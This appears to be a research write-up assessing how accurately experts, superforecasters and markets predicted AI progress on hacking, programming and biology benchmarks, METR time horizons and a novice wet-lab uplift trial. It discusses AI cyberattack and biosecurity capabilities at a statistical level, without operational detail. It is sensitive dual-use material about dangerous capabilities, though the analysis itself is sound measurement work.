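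Still, the median forecast for RE-Bench was bold and turned out to be roughly right. Human experts' best score was 1.27, the highest from eight attempts of eight hours each, so the median forecast of 1.1 meant that models would close about three quarters of the gap to that score in a year. People who forecast 1.2 or more argued that companies would optimize heavily for such tasks and that the tasks' quick feedback suited reasoning models. Most people who forecast less than 0.9 gave no real argument, and some called their answer a naive guess.

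In a pilot study by METR (2025), many experts and superforecasters already expected models to saturate RE-Bench by 2027. They therefore said that superhuman scores on its day-long tasks would do little to change their forecasts of whether AI progress was about to speed up threefold. Evidence that AI outperformed researchers on open-ended, month-long projects would matter more to them. With such evidence, the median expert would put the chance of a threefold acceleration at 20.5% and the median superforecaster at 18%.

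### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

A rise from 35% to 62% in a year is an increase in log-odds of about 0.09 a month. At that pace, models would have reached 82% around the end of November 2026, about 11 months after the date of the forecast.

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI found two common mistakes in their explanations. Many did not extrapolate from earlier scores and only remarked that the benchmark looked hard. Knowing that Cybench contains hard tasks is not enough to predict how many of them a model will solve in a year's time.

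Many also thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a strong result on a hacking test suggests that a model could help with cyberattacks and might attract scrutiny. This concern was reasonable, and o3 still had no public Cybench score in May 2025. But only one company needed to publish a high score, and Anthropic did so in November.

The wrong starting score also contributed. Binksmith and colleagues had told respondents that the best score was 35%, because they did not yet know of o1's 45%. We can estimate the effect by adding the improvement that respondents expected, measured in log-odds, to the correct score. They expected a rise from 35% to 62%, which is 1.11 in log-odds (from −0.62 to 0.49). The same rise from 45% gives 0.91, or a score of 71%. On this estimate, the wrong starting score accounts for 9 of the 20 points by which the forecast was too low, and the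 other 11 come from respondents expecting too little progress.

A high starting score may also explain why respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3 in December 2024, and the organizers later added that figure to the survey materials. The score didn't count because Binksmith and colleagues accepted only single attempts and understood it to be the best of five. The best eligible score that month was 62%. The forecast of 88% is 1.06 higher than 71.7% in log-odds, and the same rise from 62% gives between 82% and 83%, close to the actual 80.9%. Some respondents had started from 55%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

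Respondents gave other reasons for their high SWE-bench forecasts. They expected companies to work hard on a benchmark that featured prominently in product announcements, and they noted that scores often rise quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that the score had not come closer to 90%. Respondents expected companies to show off their programming scores and hide their hacking scores, and their forecasts for the two tests missed in opposite directions.

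### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

The survey also included questions on whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings by the end of 2025. The levels in OpenAI's original framework were low, medium, high and critical. The median forecast was a 60% chance that cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that model autonomy would rise from low to medium, and a 30% chance that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. A fourth question, about persuasion, lapsed when OpenAI dropped that category.

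The median respondent's Brier scores are 0.16 for cybersecurity, 0.12 for autonomy and 0.49 for weapons. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge a method.

The cybersecurity and autonomy ratings rose within about three months of the survey's close, although respondents had thought these changes only somewhat likely within the year. OpenAI's o3-mini reached medium for autonomy, and its Deep Research agent reached medium for cybersecurity, before the company replaced the framework in April 2025.

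The weapons question is harder to score. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to call it unresolvable, because the new framework tracked biological and chemical risks differently. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition. OpenAI had described its first high rating for biology as a precaution, so a stricter judge could have left the question unresolved.

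Under the old definition, a model reached the high level if it either enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningfully better help that let anyone with basic training create a known one. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, and Epoch AI thought they were right. But these respondents also doubted that models would help novices much, which was enough to make the forecast too low. Biology experts and superforecasters made a similar error in a separate study.

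### The people who forecast Cybench better

Staff at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, did well in the survey. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Vollmer and Larsen answered after OpenAI announced o3. Kokotajlo answered before the announcement and ranked 8th among the 138 people who also did.

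Cybench was one of the two questions on which these three did best relative to other respondents. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on RE-Bench, in each case having expected faster progress than occurred. This suggests that they were more optimistic about AI progress in general and gained most where other respondents were too cautious. It is weaker evidence that they had particular insight into hacking.

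Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, also overestimated progress on almost every benchmark. Planned Obsolescence dates her forecasts to December 13, 2024, a week before o3 was announced, so she made them without its results.

Expecting AI to advance quickly was not enough to forecast well. People who expected human-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in their accuracy. Those who expected it later scored slightly better.

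### The small Metaculus crowd

Metaculus, a website where people publish and update forecasts, carried the same questions, but very few people answered them. In an early snapshot of its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, the Cybench estimate from three forecasters was 62.3%, almost the same as the median in the much larger survey. The estimate had moved by nearly 10 points within a week, which can easily happen when one person joins or changes an answer. The other early estimates were 1.01 for RE-Bench, from three people, and 77.3% for SWE-bench Verified, from four.

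The last estimate on Metaculus' *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?* is 82.6%, from nine forecasters. It is within a point of the outcome, but it can't be compared fairly with a forecast made a year ahead, because forecasters could revise their answers as new results appeared. Anyone who revised after Anthropic published its 82% score was mostly reporting a known result.

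Useful evidence appeared well before November. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues noted that o1 had solved 23% of OpenAI's own professional-level hacking challenges, o3 had solved 58% and Deep Research had solved 70%. If the full improvement from o1 to o3 had carried over to Cybench, o1's 45% there would have become about 79%. The calculation is rough because the two sets of challenges differ, but it shows why a forecast of 62% already looked low by the spring. Being able to revise a forecast was therefore valuable, but the survey's respondents could answer only once.

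### The hacking forecast in *AI 2027*

Romeo Dean, one of the organizers of the AI Digest survey, also wrote the hacking forecast for *AI 2027*. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) predicted that the leading American company's best model would solve 80% of Cybench in December 2025 and 100% in December 2026. The forecasts for the leading Chinese company were 50% and 90%.

Dean fitted a logistic curve to past scores, as Pimpale and colleagues had done. The American forecast starts from 40% in December 2024, and its log-odds rise by about 0.15 a month, more than one and a half times as fast as the survey respondents expected. The forecast for 2025 was two points below the 82% that Opus 4.5 scored.

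But Dean's forecast was for a score under easier conditions. It covered the best model inside the company, whether or not the public could use it, and allowed up to ten tries at each task, with feedback on whether an answer was right. Opus 4.5 was a public model, and Anthropic reported its average score on single attempts. Under Dean's rules, the best score would almost certainly have been higher than 82%. Dean also required the model to cost no more than a person doing the same work, which could have lowered the score, but probably by less than the other rules would have raised it.

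Progress then outpaced the forecast. At 0.15 a month, the curve reaches 93% at about the end of August 2026, nearly seven months after Claude Opus 4.6 reached that score in February.

Because Cybench would soon be saturated, Dean also forecast a "hacking horizon", the length of hacking task that a model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a top team of five would need. Dean expected the horizon to rise from 10 minutes in December 2024 to 50 minutes in December 2025 and 5 hours in December 2026.

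The 5-hour figure comes from the hardest Cybench task, which took the first team to solve it about 25 hours. A model with a perfect score can solve tasks of that length. However, competition organizers choose problems they know are solvable, while real attackers may need to try several approaches before one works. Dean assumed that attackers would need about five attempts of equal length, and divided 25 hours by five.

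AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", allows a rough check of Dean's forecast. It would take one expert about 20 hours, or a team of five about 4 hours if they could share the work perfectly. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts in spring 2026, so its time horizon on this kind of task was probably at least 4 hours. Dean's forecast reaches 4 hours in November. This suggests the forecast was more than six months too slow, although a single undefended network does not represent all hacking well.

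For dates after December 2026, Dean stopped relying on hacking scores and assumed that hacking ability would grow along with AI's contribution to AI research, which *AI 2027* predicted would increase very rapidly. The horizon therefore jumps to 24 hours in April 2027, 400 hours in August and 200,000 hours in December. These numbers could be wrong because of the scenario's predictions about AI research, even if the Cybench curve is correct.

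The early hacking numbers are also an exception within *AI 2027*. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress was only about 65% as fast as predicted. It judged models very strong at helping human hackers but was unsure how well they could work alone. It published this assessment early in 2026, shortly before AISI's spring results.

By contrast, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that AI agents had improved at programming faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Part of the change came from METR's revised measurements rather than new progress.

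### The 2026 panel on METR's time horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its eighth round, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists predicted the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, as measured by METR. They started from a figure of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

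On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos Preview. That result already exceeded the public's forecast for December and came within 18 minutes of the experts' forecast. Naam gives a somewhat higher figure of four hours for the same model.

The last models METR added before the survey opened were GPT-5.4 on April 10 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on April 15. Panelists who answered before May 8 had no METR result for Mythos Preview, so they were making a real forecast. Those who answered in the survey's last four days could have seen it. If some of them raised their answers because of it, the medians would otherwise have been even lower.

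Anthropic had published the system card for Mythos Preview, which included a perfect Cybench score, almost two weeks before the survey opened. Panelists could therefore have expected METR's next chart update to show a large increase, though they could not have known how large.

They could also have used a faster trend. Rising from 1.5 hours on April 20 to 3.4 hours at the end of December requires a doubling time of about seven months, which is close to METR's original estimate but much slower than recent growth. At the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI calculated without Mythos Preview, 1.5 hours in April would become 6 hours by the end of the year.

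The experts were more cautious still in their longer forecast, giving a median date of 2030 for 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Combined with the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours for 2026, their 2030 date implies a doubling time of roughly two and a half to three years, about four or five times as long as the one they expected for the rest of 2026. Medians from separate questions may not be consistent with each other, and the experts may have been allowing for a slowdown in AI investment or for METR running out of suitable tasks. But METR's data at the time did not show the doubling time lengthening in this way.

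The year's final figure may never be precise, because METR's earlier suite had too few long tasks. But Naam's extrapolation from METR's chart implies 80% time horizons of about six to nine hours for recent models. If that is roughly right, the panel's forecast for December was too low by at least a factor of two.

Using the *AI 2027* model, AI Futures Project calculated that a typical path matching the scenario's speed would reach an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026, 35 times the experts' median. The measured horizon was almost exactly on this path in early 2026, but such an early match proves little. To stay on the path from April's 1.5 hours, the horizon would have had to double about every six weeks. On Naam's figures, the forecast was too high by a factor of at least 13.

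### Other bets on METR's 50% horizon

More people forecast METR's 50% horizon, which Cotra had also forecast in January. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* is a market in which people bet play money on the longest horizon METR will report by the end of the year. In one snapshot, bettors gave a 71% chance of more than 16 hours, 53% of more than 20 and 34% of more than 24. Their median was therefore a little over 20 hours, slightly below Cotra's 24. The snapshot is undated, but it probably comes from before METR published its result for Opus 4.6 in February, because bettors did not yet regard six hours as certain.

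METR's own staff did not expect much more. In an informal poll described in a comment on Manifold, 12 of them gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. The person who ran the poll thought the sample leaned slightly towards people who expected rapid progress. Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours by May. If the horizon doubled every four months starting from Opus 4.6, it would reach about 78 hours by the end of December, well over twice the 32 hours in the poll.

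## Expert forecasts in biology, for written tests and for laboratory work

In early 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters about the VCT, a test of practical virology knowledge. The median respondent thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Later that year a second group forecast how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, and most of them overestimated it.

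### The forecast for a team of virologists

TIME reports that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it covered 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. More than three quarters had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

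Respondents first estimated the risk that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for each of 13 hypothetical AI abilities, such as matching the top virology team on the VCT, supposing that tests in early 2026 had shown that ability. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. Respondents also forecast when AI would reach each ability, and most experts thought it would probably do so between 2030 and 2040.

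The top team was the best of five teams of virologists. Respondents did not have its score, because the institute and SecureBio measured it only after the survey had shown how important experts considered this result. The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that models had already crossed the threshold.

The best score among five teams is a high threshold but an imprecise one. The best of five random teams of virologists would on average beat about 83% of all possible teams, but another five could easily have produced a higher or lower top score. The risk question was also about matching the top team, while the date question was about outperforming it. A strict judge might want a model that clearly beat o3's 43.8%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4% a year later, so the stricter reading would probably delay the date by no more than a year.

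The median forecast was therefore at least 56 months too late if "after 2030" means after the start of that year, and at least 68 months too late if it means after the end. Even if the stricter reading adds a year's delay, the forecast was more than three and a half years too late.

A median date shows only that a respondent gave less than 50% to the whole period before it, not how much of that probability they gave to the first few months. A respondent whose median was January 2030, and who thought the event equally likely in every month until it happened, would have given it about a 4.5% chance of happening between January and April 2025. That forecast would have a Brier score of 0.91, where 1 is the worst possible. Someone who expected AI to improve gradually towards the threshold would have given those months an even lower chance.

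### Why respondents expected it so late

SecureBio published the VCT two months after the survey closed, so respondents had no public scores to extrapolate. According to TIME, they also didn't know that SecureBio was already testing models on it. Gemini 1.5 Pro had beaten the median virologist in February 2024, about a year before the respondents answered. Part of their error was therefore in misjudging what AI could already do, rather than how fast it would improve. The Cybench forecast by Pimpale and colleagues had a similar problem, since its starting point was low.

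Respondents also had to guess how well the virologists would do. Individual virologists averaged only 22.1%, but someone who imagined a top team scoring 90% would have forecast when a model would reach 90%. The best score in Anthropic's results was still 59% in September 2026, so a respondent with an accurate view of AI progress could have given a date years too late just by overestimating the humans. We don't know how many respondents made this mistake.

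Experts may also have thought troubleshooting was especially hard for AI to learn. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the study, told TIME that safety experts had long seen it as a major obstacle for terrorists trying to make a biological weapon. People usually learn troubleshooting by doing experiments, so it was reasonable to doubt that a model could learn it from text. But the experts' view of their own work can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters, whom the institute had chosen for their record on geopolitical questions, also expected AI to take until about 2030.

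The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that experts were underestimating current models, and TIME likewise reported that respondents misjudged the pace of AI progress. The institute thought models had probably also reached another of the 13 levels, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. If so, the experts' underestimation was not limited to one unfamiliar test.

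### A trial with 153 novices

The VCT measures whether a model can answer an expert's question, not whether a beginner can use the answers to do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the second question directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025.

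The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The team randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a short course on using AI, but no instructions for the experiments.

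The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate by itself. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The table compares these results with the success rates the team had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

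| Task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Actual, internet only | Actual, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The team had expected AI to help most with DNA assembly, but it seems to have made no difference to the final success rate there. Both groups also found DNA assembly and virus production much harder than planned. Cell culture went better, although many people had expected it to be difficult because it depends on hands-on skills such as keeping samples sterile and judging whether cells look healthy.

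Dropouts don't explain the low success rates. The team counted 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures, but leaving them out would raise the overall rates to no more than 6.3% with AI and 7.8% without it. The team also lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended, before finding out who was in which group, and this could only have raised the success rates.

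AI did seem to help people get further. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Among people who attended regularly, 80% of those with AI completed the cell culture task, compared with 62.5% of those without, a difference that would be unlikely by chance alone (P = 0.025). But the team made several comparisons and didn't adjust for that.

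### What forecasters expected from the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
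| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. Every group overestimated the number of successes and expected AI to increase it.

The overall forecast for the internet-only group could have been right. If each person had a 12% chance of success, five or fewer of the 76 would succeed about 9% of the time. The 27% forecast for the AI group was too high for chance to explain the result. At that rate, four or fewer of the 77 people would succeed about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, a result that low would occur only about 0.3% of the time.

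The trial is much less clear about how much AI helped, because so few people succeeded in either group. The forecasts implied that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. A standard 95% interval for the actual difference runs from about −10 to +7 points, which rules out a 15-point gain. But the forecasts also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial can't rule that out, because Hong and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio between the groups.

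The team had recruited enough people to detect the large effect it expected. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. An analysis that combined all five tasks, including two outside the core set, estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

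### Superforecasters and virologists

Superforecasters' predictions were closest to both success rates, and virologists' were furthest away. The groups were small, so the differences between their forecasts could be due to chance. The largest difference was between virologists and everyone else in forecasts of the AI group's success rate (P = 0.065).

Parry and colleagues also ranked respondents by their accuracy on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If virologists had been as accurate as the others, there would have been about a 1.5% chance that none of them made the top 15. This makes it more likely that virologists really were worse at these forecasts, though all 12 answers may depend on the same few surprises.

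The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate beginners. They expected 30% of the internet-only group to succeed, more than four times the actual rate. They expected AI to raise the success rate to 40%, which is 1.33 times as high and almost exactly matches the trial's combined estimate of 1.32. The superforecasters expected the rate to double. If the combined estimate is right, the virologists were best at predicting how much AI would change the success rate, despite being worst at predicting the rate itself.

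One possible explanation is that people who work in laboratories every day forget how many small things a beginner can get wrong. The trial team made the same forecasting error after consulting experts and running pilot tests, and its assumed rates were further from the results than the median forecasts were.

Participants also overestimated how much AI would help. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people in the group with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

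### Novices working at a computer

Another study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave novices AI help with biology tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. It used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which also covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Participants could use several models, including o3, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

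Novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it. The study's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. The table gives the results for three tests.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | 43.8% (o3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average model) |
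| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | — | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best model) |

Novices with AI beat the experts on the VCT but scored about 16 points lower than o3 alone. The comparison with o3 is approximate because its score comes from SecureBio's original VCT results. On the molecular biology test, the novices scored about half as high as the best model. Much of the gap between what a model can do and what a novice can do with it therefore already appears on written tests.

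Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants often used the models poorly. Most tried to check the models' answers, but a novice may reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The gap doesn't appear on every test. On the pathogen test, novices with AI did as well as the average model, and on a set of very hard exam questions they beat the best model.

AI also gave no measurable advantage on a long virology design task. Novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. The organizers gave everyone an important published paper, which may have removed most of the need for AI to find information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret.

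Only ten people in the study took the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI, and another 47 did the programming and long-form tasks. The comparison with experts also favors the novices, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. These problems make the exact scores uncertain, but they probably don't explain a fivefold difference on the VCT between novices with and without AI.

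### Where the laboratory trial lost the advantage

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both studies, suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The trial supports this only in part. AI seemed to help with cell culture, one of the most hands-on tasks, but not with completing DNA assembly, which requires analyzing sequences and choosing the right materials. The models often got both wrong. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet-only group, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

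Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in benchmarks such as the VCT. An expert knows what to ask, which details to include and when an answer looks wrong. A novice has to work without that knowledge. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment can show things they would not know how to describe. But participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so using it more might not have helped.

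The two studies also measure success differently. A written test gives credit for each correct answer, while the trial counted a participant who completed two of the three core tasks as a failure. AI can therefore help participants with almost every step and still produce little or no visible increase in the number who finish.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, warned in an article for METR (2026) that such trials may underestimate what models can do in the real world, where people have longer to learn how to use them and others can build better tools. But the trial also made some things easier than in reality. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that participants had all the equipment they needed and that the virus they made is generally considered simpler to build than influenza.

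### Too slow on the test, too optimistic about the laboratory

Respondents to the first survey predicted when future models would reach a given level, and their dates were far too late. Respondents to the second estimated how much existing models were helping people in a trial that had already begun. They overestimated the usefulness of mid-2025 models, but that doesn't mean they expected AI to improve too quickly.

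The second group may also have been influenced by SecureBio's announcement, made before they answered, that o3 outperformed most virologists on the VCT. Anyone who treated that score as a measure of practical help would have expected AI to do well in the trial. The trial gives some support to respondents in the AI Digest survey, whose 30% forecast for OpenAI's biological risk rating reflected doubts that models would help novices much.

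The same distinction matters for the forecast that an AI matching top virologists would raise the yearly risk of a major epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. TIME reported that AI could already have made such epidemics five times more likely. But the second group answered after o3 had reached that level, and its median estimate of the risk for 2028 was 0.3%. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the groups had different members and AI companies had added safeguards in the meantime. Still, forecasters in general did not adopt the higher estimate after an AI passed the test.

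Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what results from a future trial would raise the estimate. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate would be 0.7%.

Models have continued to improve on written tests. In November 2026 the *Beam Model Technical Report* gave scores of 48.3% to 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, against an expert reference score of 31%. The laboratory trial, however, tested models from mid-2025. Repeating it would be slow and expensive. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, and companies released four new leading models while it was running.

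After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. In a group of 77 people, that is about five successes versus about eight, a difference too small for a trial of the same size to detect reliably.

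## Whether the jumps could have been foreseen

The hacking results of April 2026 exceeded most forecasts. Anyone extending AISI's earlier trend would have expected them more than a year later. AISI ranks that month's gains, by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, among the largest since it began testing. But people who closely studied the results disagreed about whether there had been a jump.

Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview's gains were above its previous trend. Chris Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee in June that the newest models' hacking abilities followed a longstanding trend and should have surprised nobody. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support and whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI.

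### How the ECI puts models on one scale

Single benchmarks can't settle this dispute, because several were close to their maximum by April. According to Epoch AI, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining scores from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses an approach from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams.

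Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI uses the same S-shaped curve that Pimpale and colleagues fitted to Cybench, in which a model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. But Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores. Scores from models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one determine the difference in difficulty between the two, so a 2023 model can be compared with a 2026 model even if they have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

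Epoch AI found that the best models without step-by-step reasoning gained about 6 points a year, while the best reasoning models have gained about 14 a year since September 2024. The faster pace helps explain why 2025 surprised so many forecasters. Extending the earlier trend gives about 141 points for the start of 2026, but GPT-5.2 Pro had already reached 155 in December 2025.

One sign of the change was public by December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7. The older trend line stood at 134.3 at that point, and the top of its 90% range was 139.2. Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts two months later. However, Epoch AI drew this version of the line with data from September 2026. A forecaster in December 2024 would have seen one model far above the trend, without knowing whether the next would be too.

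### Anthropic's trend and the industry's

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for a change of pace, Anthropic split its record at one of the three models before Mythos Preview and fitted a straight line to each part. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which model it used for the split.

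The high end of that range deserves little weight. If the split falls at Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview alone determines the later slope, so the slope depends heavily on that model's date. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6. If it had waited until June 9, when it released Mythos 5, the same gain would have been spread over 124 days and the slope would have halved. Anthropic also warned that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely, and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could change its score.

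A faster pace would be more likely to last if AI were speeding up its own development. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that this had not caused the bend:

- The researchers responsible for the gains it could identify said that AI had given them no significant help.
- Any help would have come from older, weaker models, so the bend could not reflect Mythos Preview's own contribution to research.
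- Several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution looked smaller once Anthropic checked them.
- Staff thought the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, and Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

The last estimate implies a modest effect. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, and doubling progress takes a 40-fold productivity gain, then a fourfold gain speeds progress up by about 30%.

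Anthropic called the interviews with its researchers its most direct evidence, but shared the details only with outside reviewers because the research was sensitive. If Anthropic's account is right, the main cause of the jump was an unpublished advance made by humans, which no outside forecaster could have included in a model.

Anthropic's chart shows only its own models. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi relays Naam's argument that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's trend but not the industry's, because Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's and were now narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether Naam's comparison was meaningful.

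Epoch AI's scores support Naam. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 a month later. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models does not include Mythos Preview, but *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis from May 2026, estimated its score at 160.4 using Epoch AI's code and public scores. At the industry's pace, the gain over Opus 4.6 would have taken more than four months but took two, and the gain over GPT-5.4 Pro would have taken about a month and a half but took one. These comparisons are approximate because Epoch AI has since recalculated its scores.

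General ability did not keep accelerating after April either. Claude Fable 5, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5, was half a point above the trend line in June. By mid-August the line had risen another 2.5 points, but no model released by then had scored higher than Fable 5.

### The evidence that hacking stayed on trend

Meserole's main evidence was a forecast for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real software problems. Pimpale and colleagues had predicted a score of 87% for January 2026. The leading models scored around 80% early in the year, and Mythos Preview later scored 93.9%, which Meserole considered only slightly above the projection. The forecast curve reaches 93.9% in June or July, so Mythos Preview got there two or three months early.

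Meserole cited the paper's forecast for SWE-bench, a software engineering test, rather than its forecast for Cybench, a hacking test. Models beat the Cybench forecast by 16 points.

The SWE-bench score is also suspect. *How good is Mythos?* points out that OpenAI had found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 problems, which would make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. A model that scores 93.9% must have solved more than half of those 82. Anthropic did not think memorized answers were the main reason for its model's improvement, but the paper describes that view as hard to reconcile with the faults.

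Meserole's other evidence was that AI agents had been finding unknown software flaws for nearly two years. One agent found a flaw in the SQLite database in summer 2024, a Berkeley team's agents found 15 flaws in spring 2025, and Google's found about 20 that summer. These counts show that this kind of ability was not new in 2026, but they don't establish a rate of progress, because the teams searched different software with different resources.

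Epoch AI assessed the ability to find flaws separately from the ability to build working attacks on them. It could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported at 21 organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so more searching might explain much of the rise. On curl, a heavily checked open-source program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

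Epoch AI found a clear jump in models' ability to build cyberattacks. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into its Cyber-ECI and fitted a line to results since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

*How good is Mythos?* had also pooled hacking tests, and put Mythos Preview only three weeks ahead of trend. Its estimate differs partly because it was written before AISI published results for the stronger, later version of the model. Epoch AI found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5. The paper also used the median lead across tests, which limits the influence of a large jump on a few of them.

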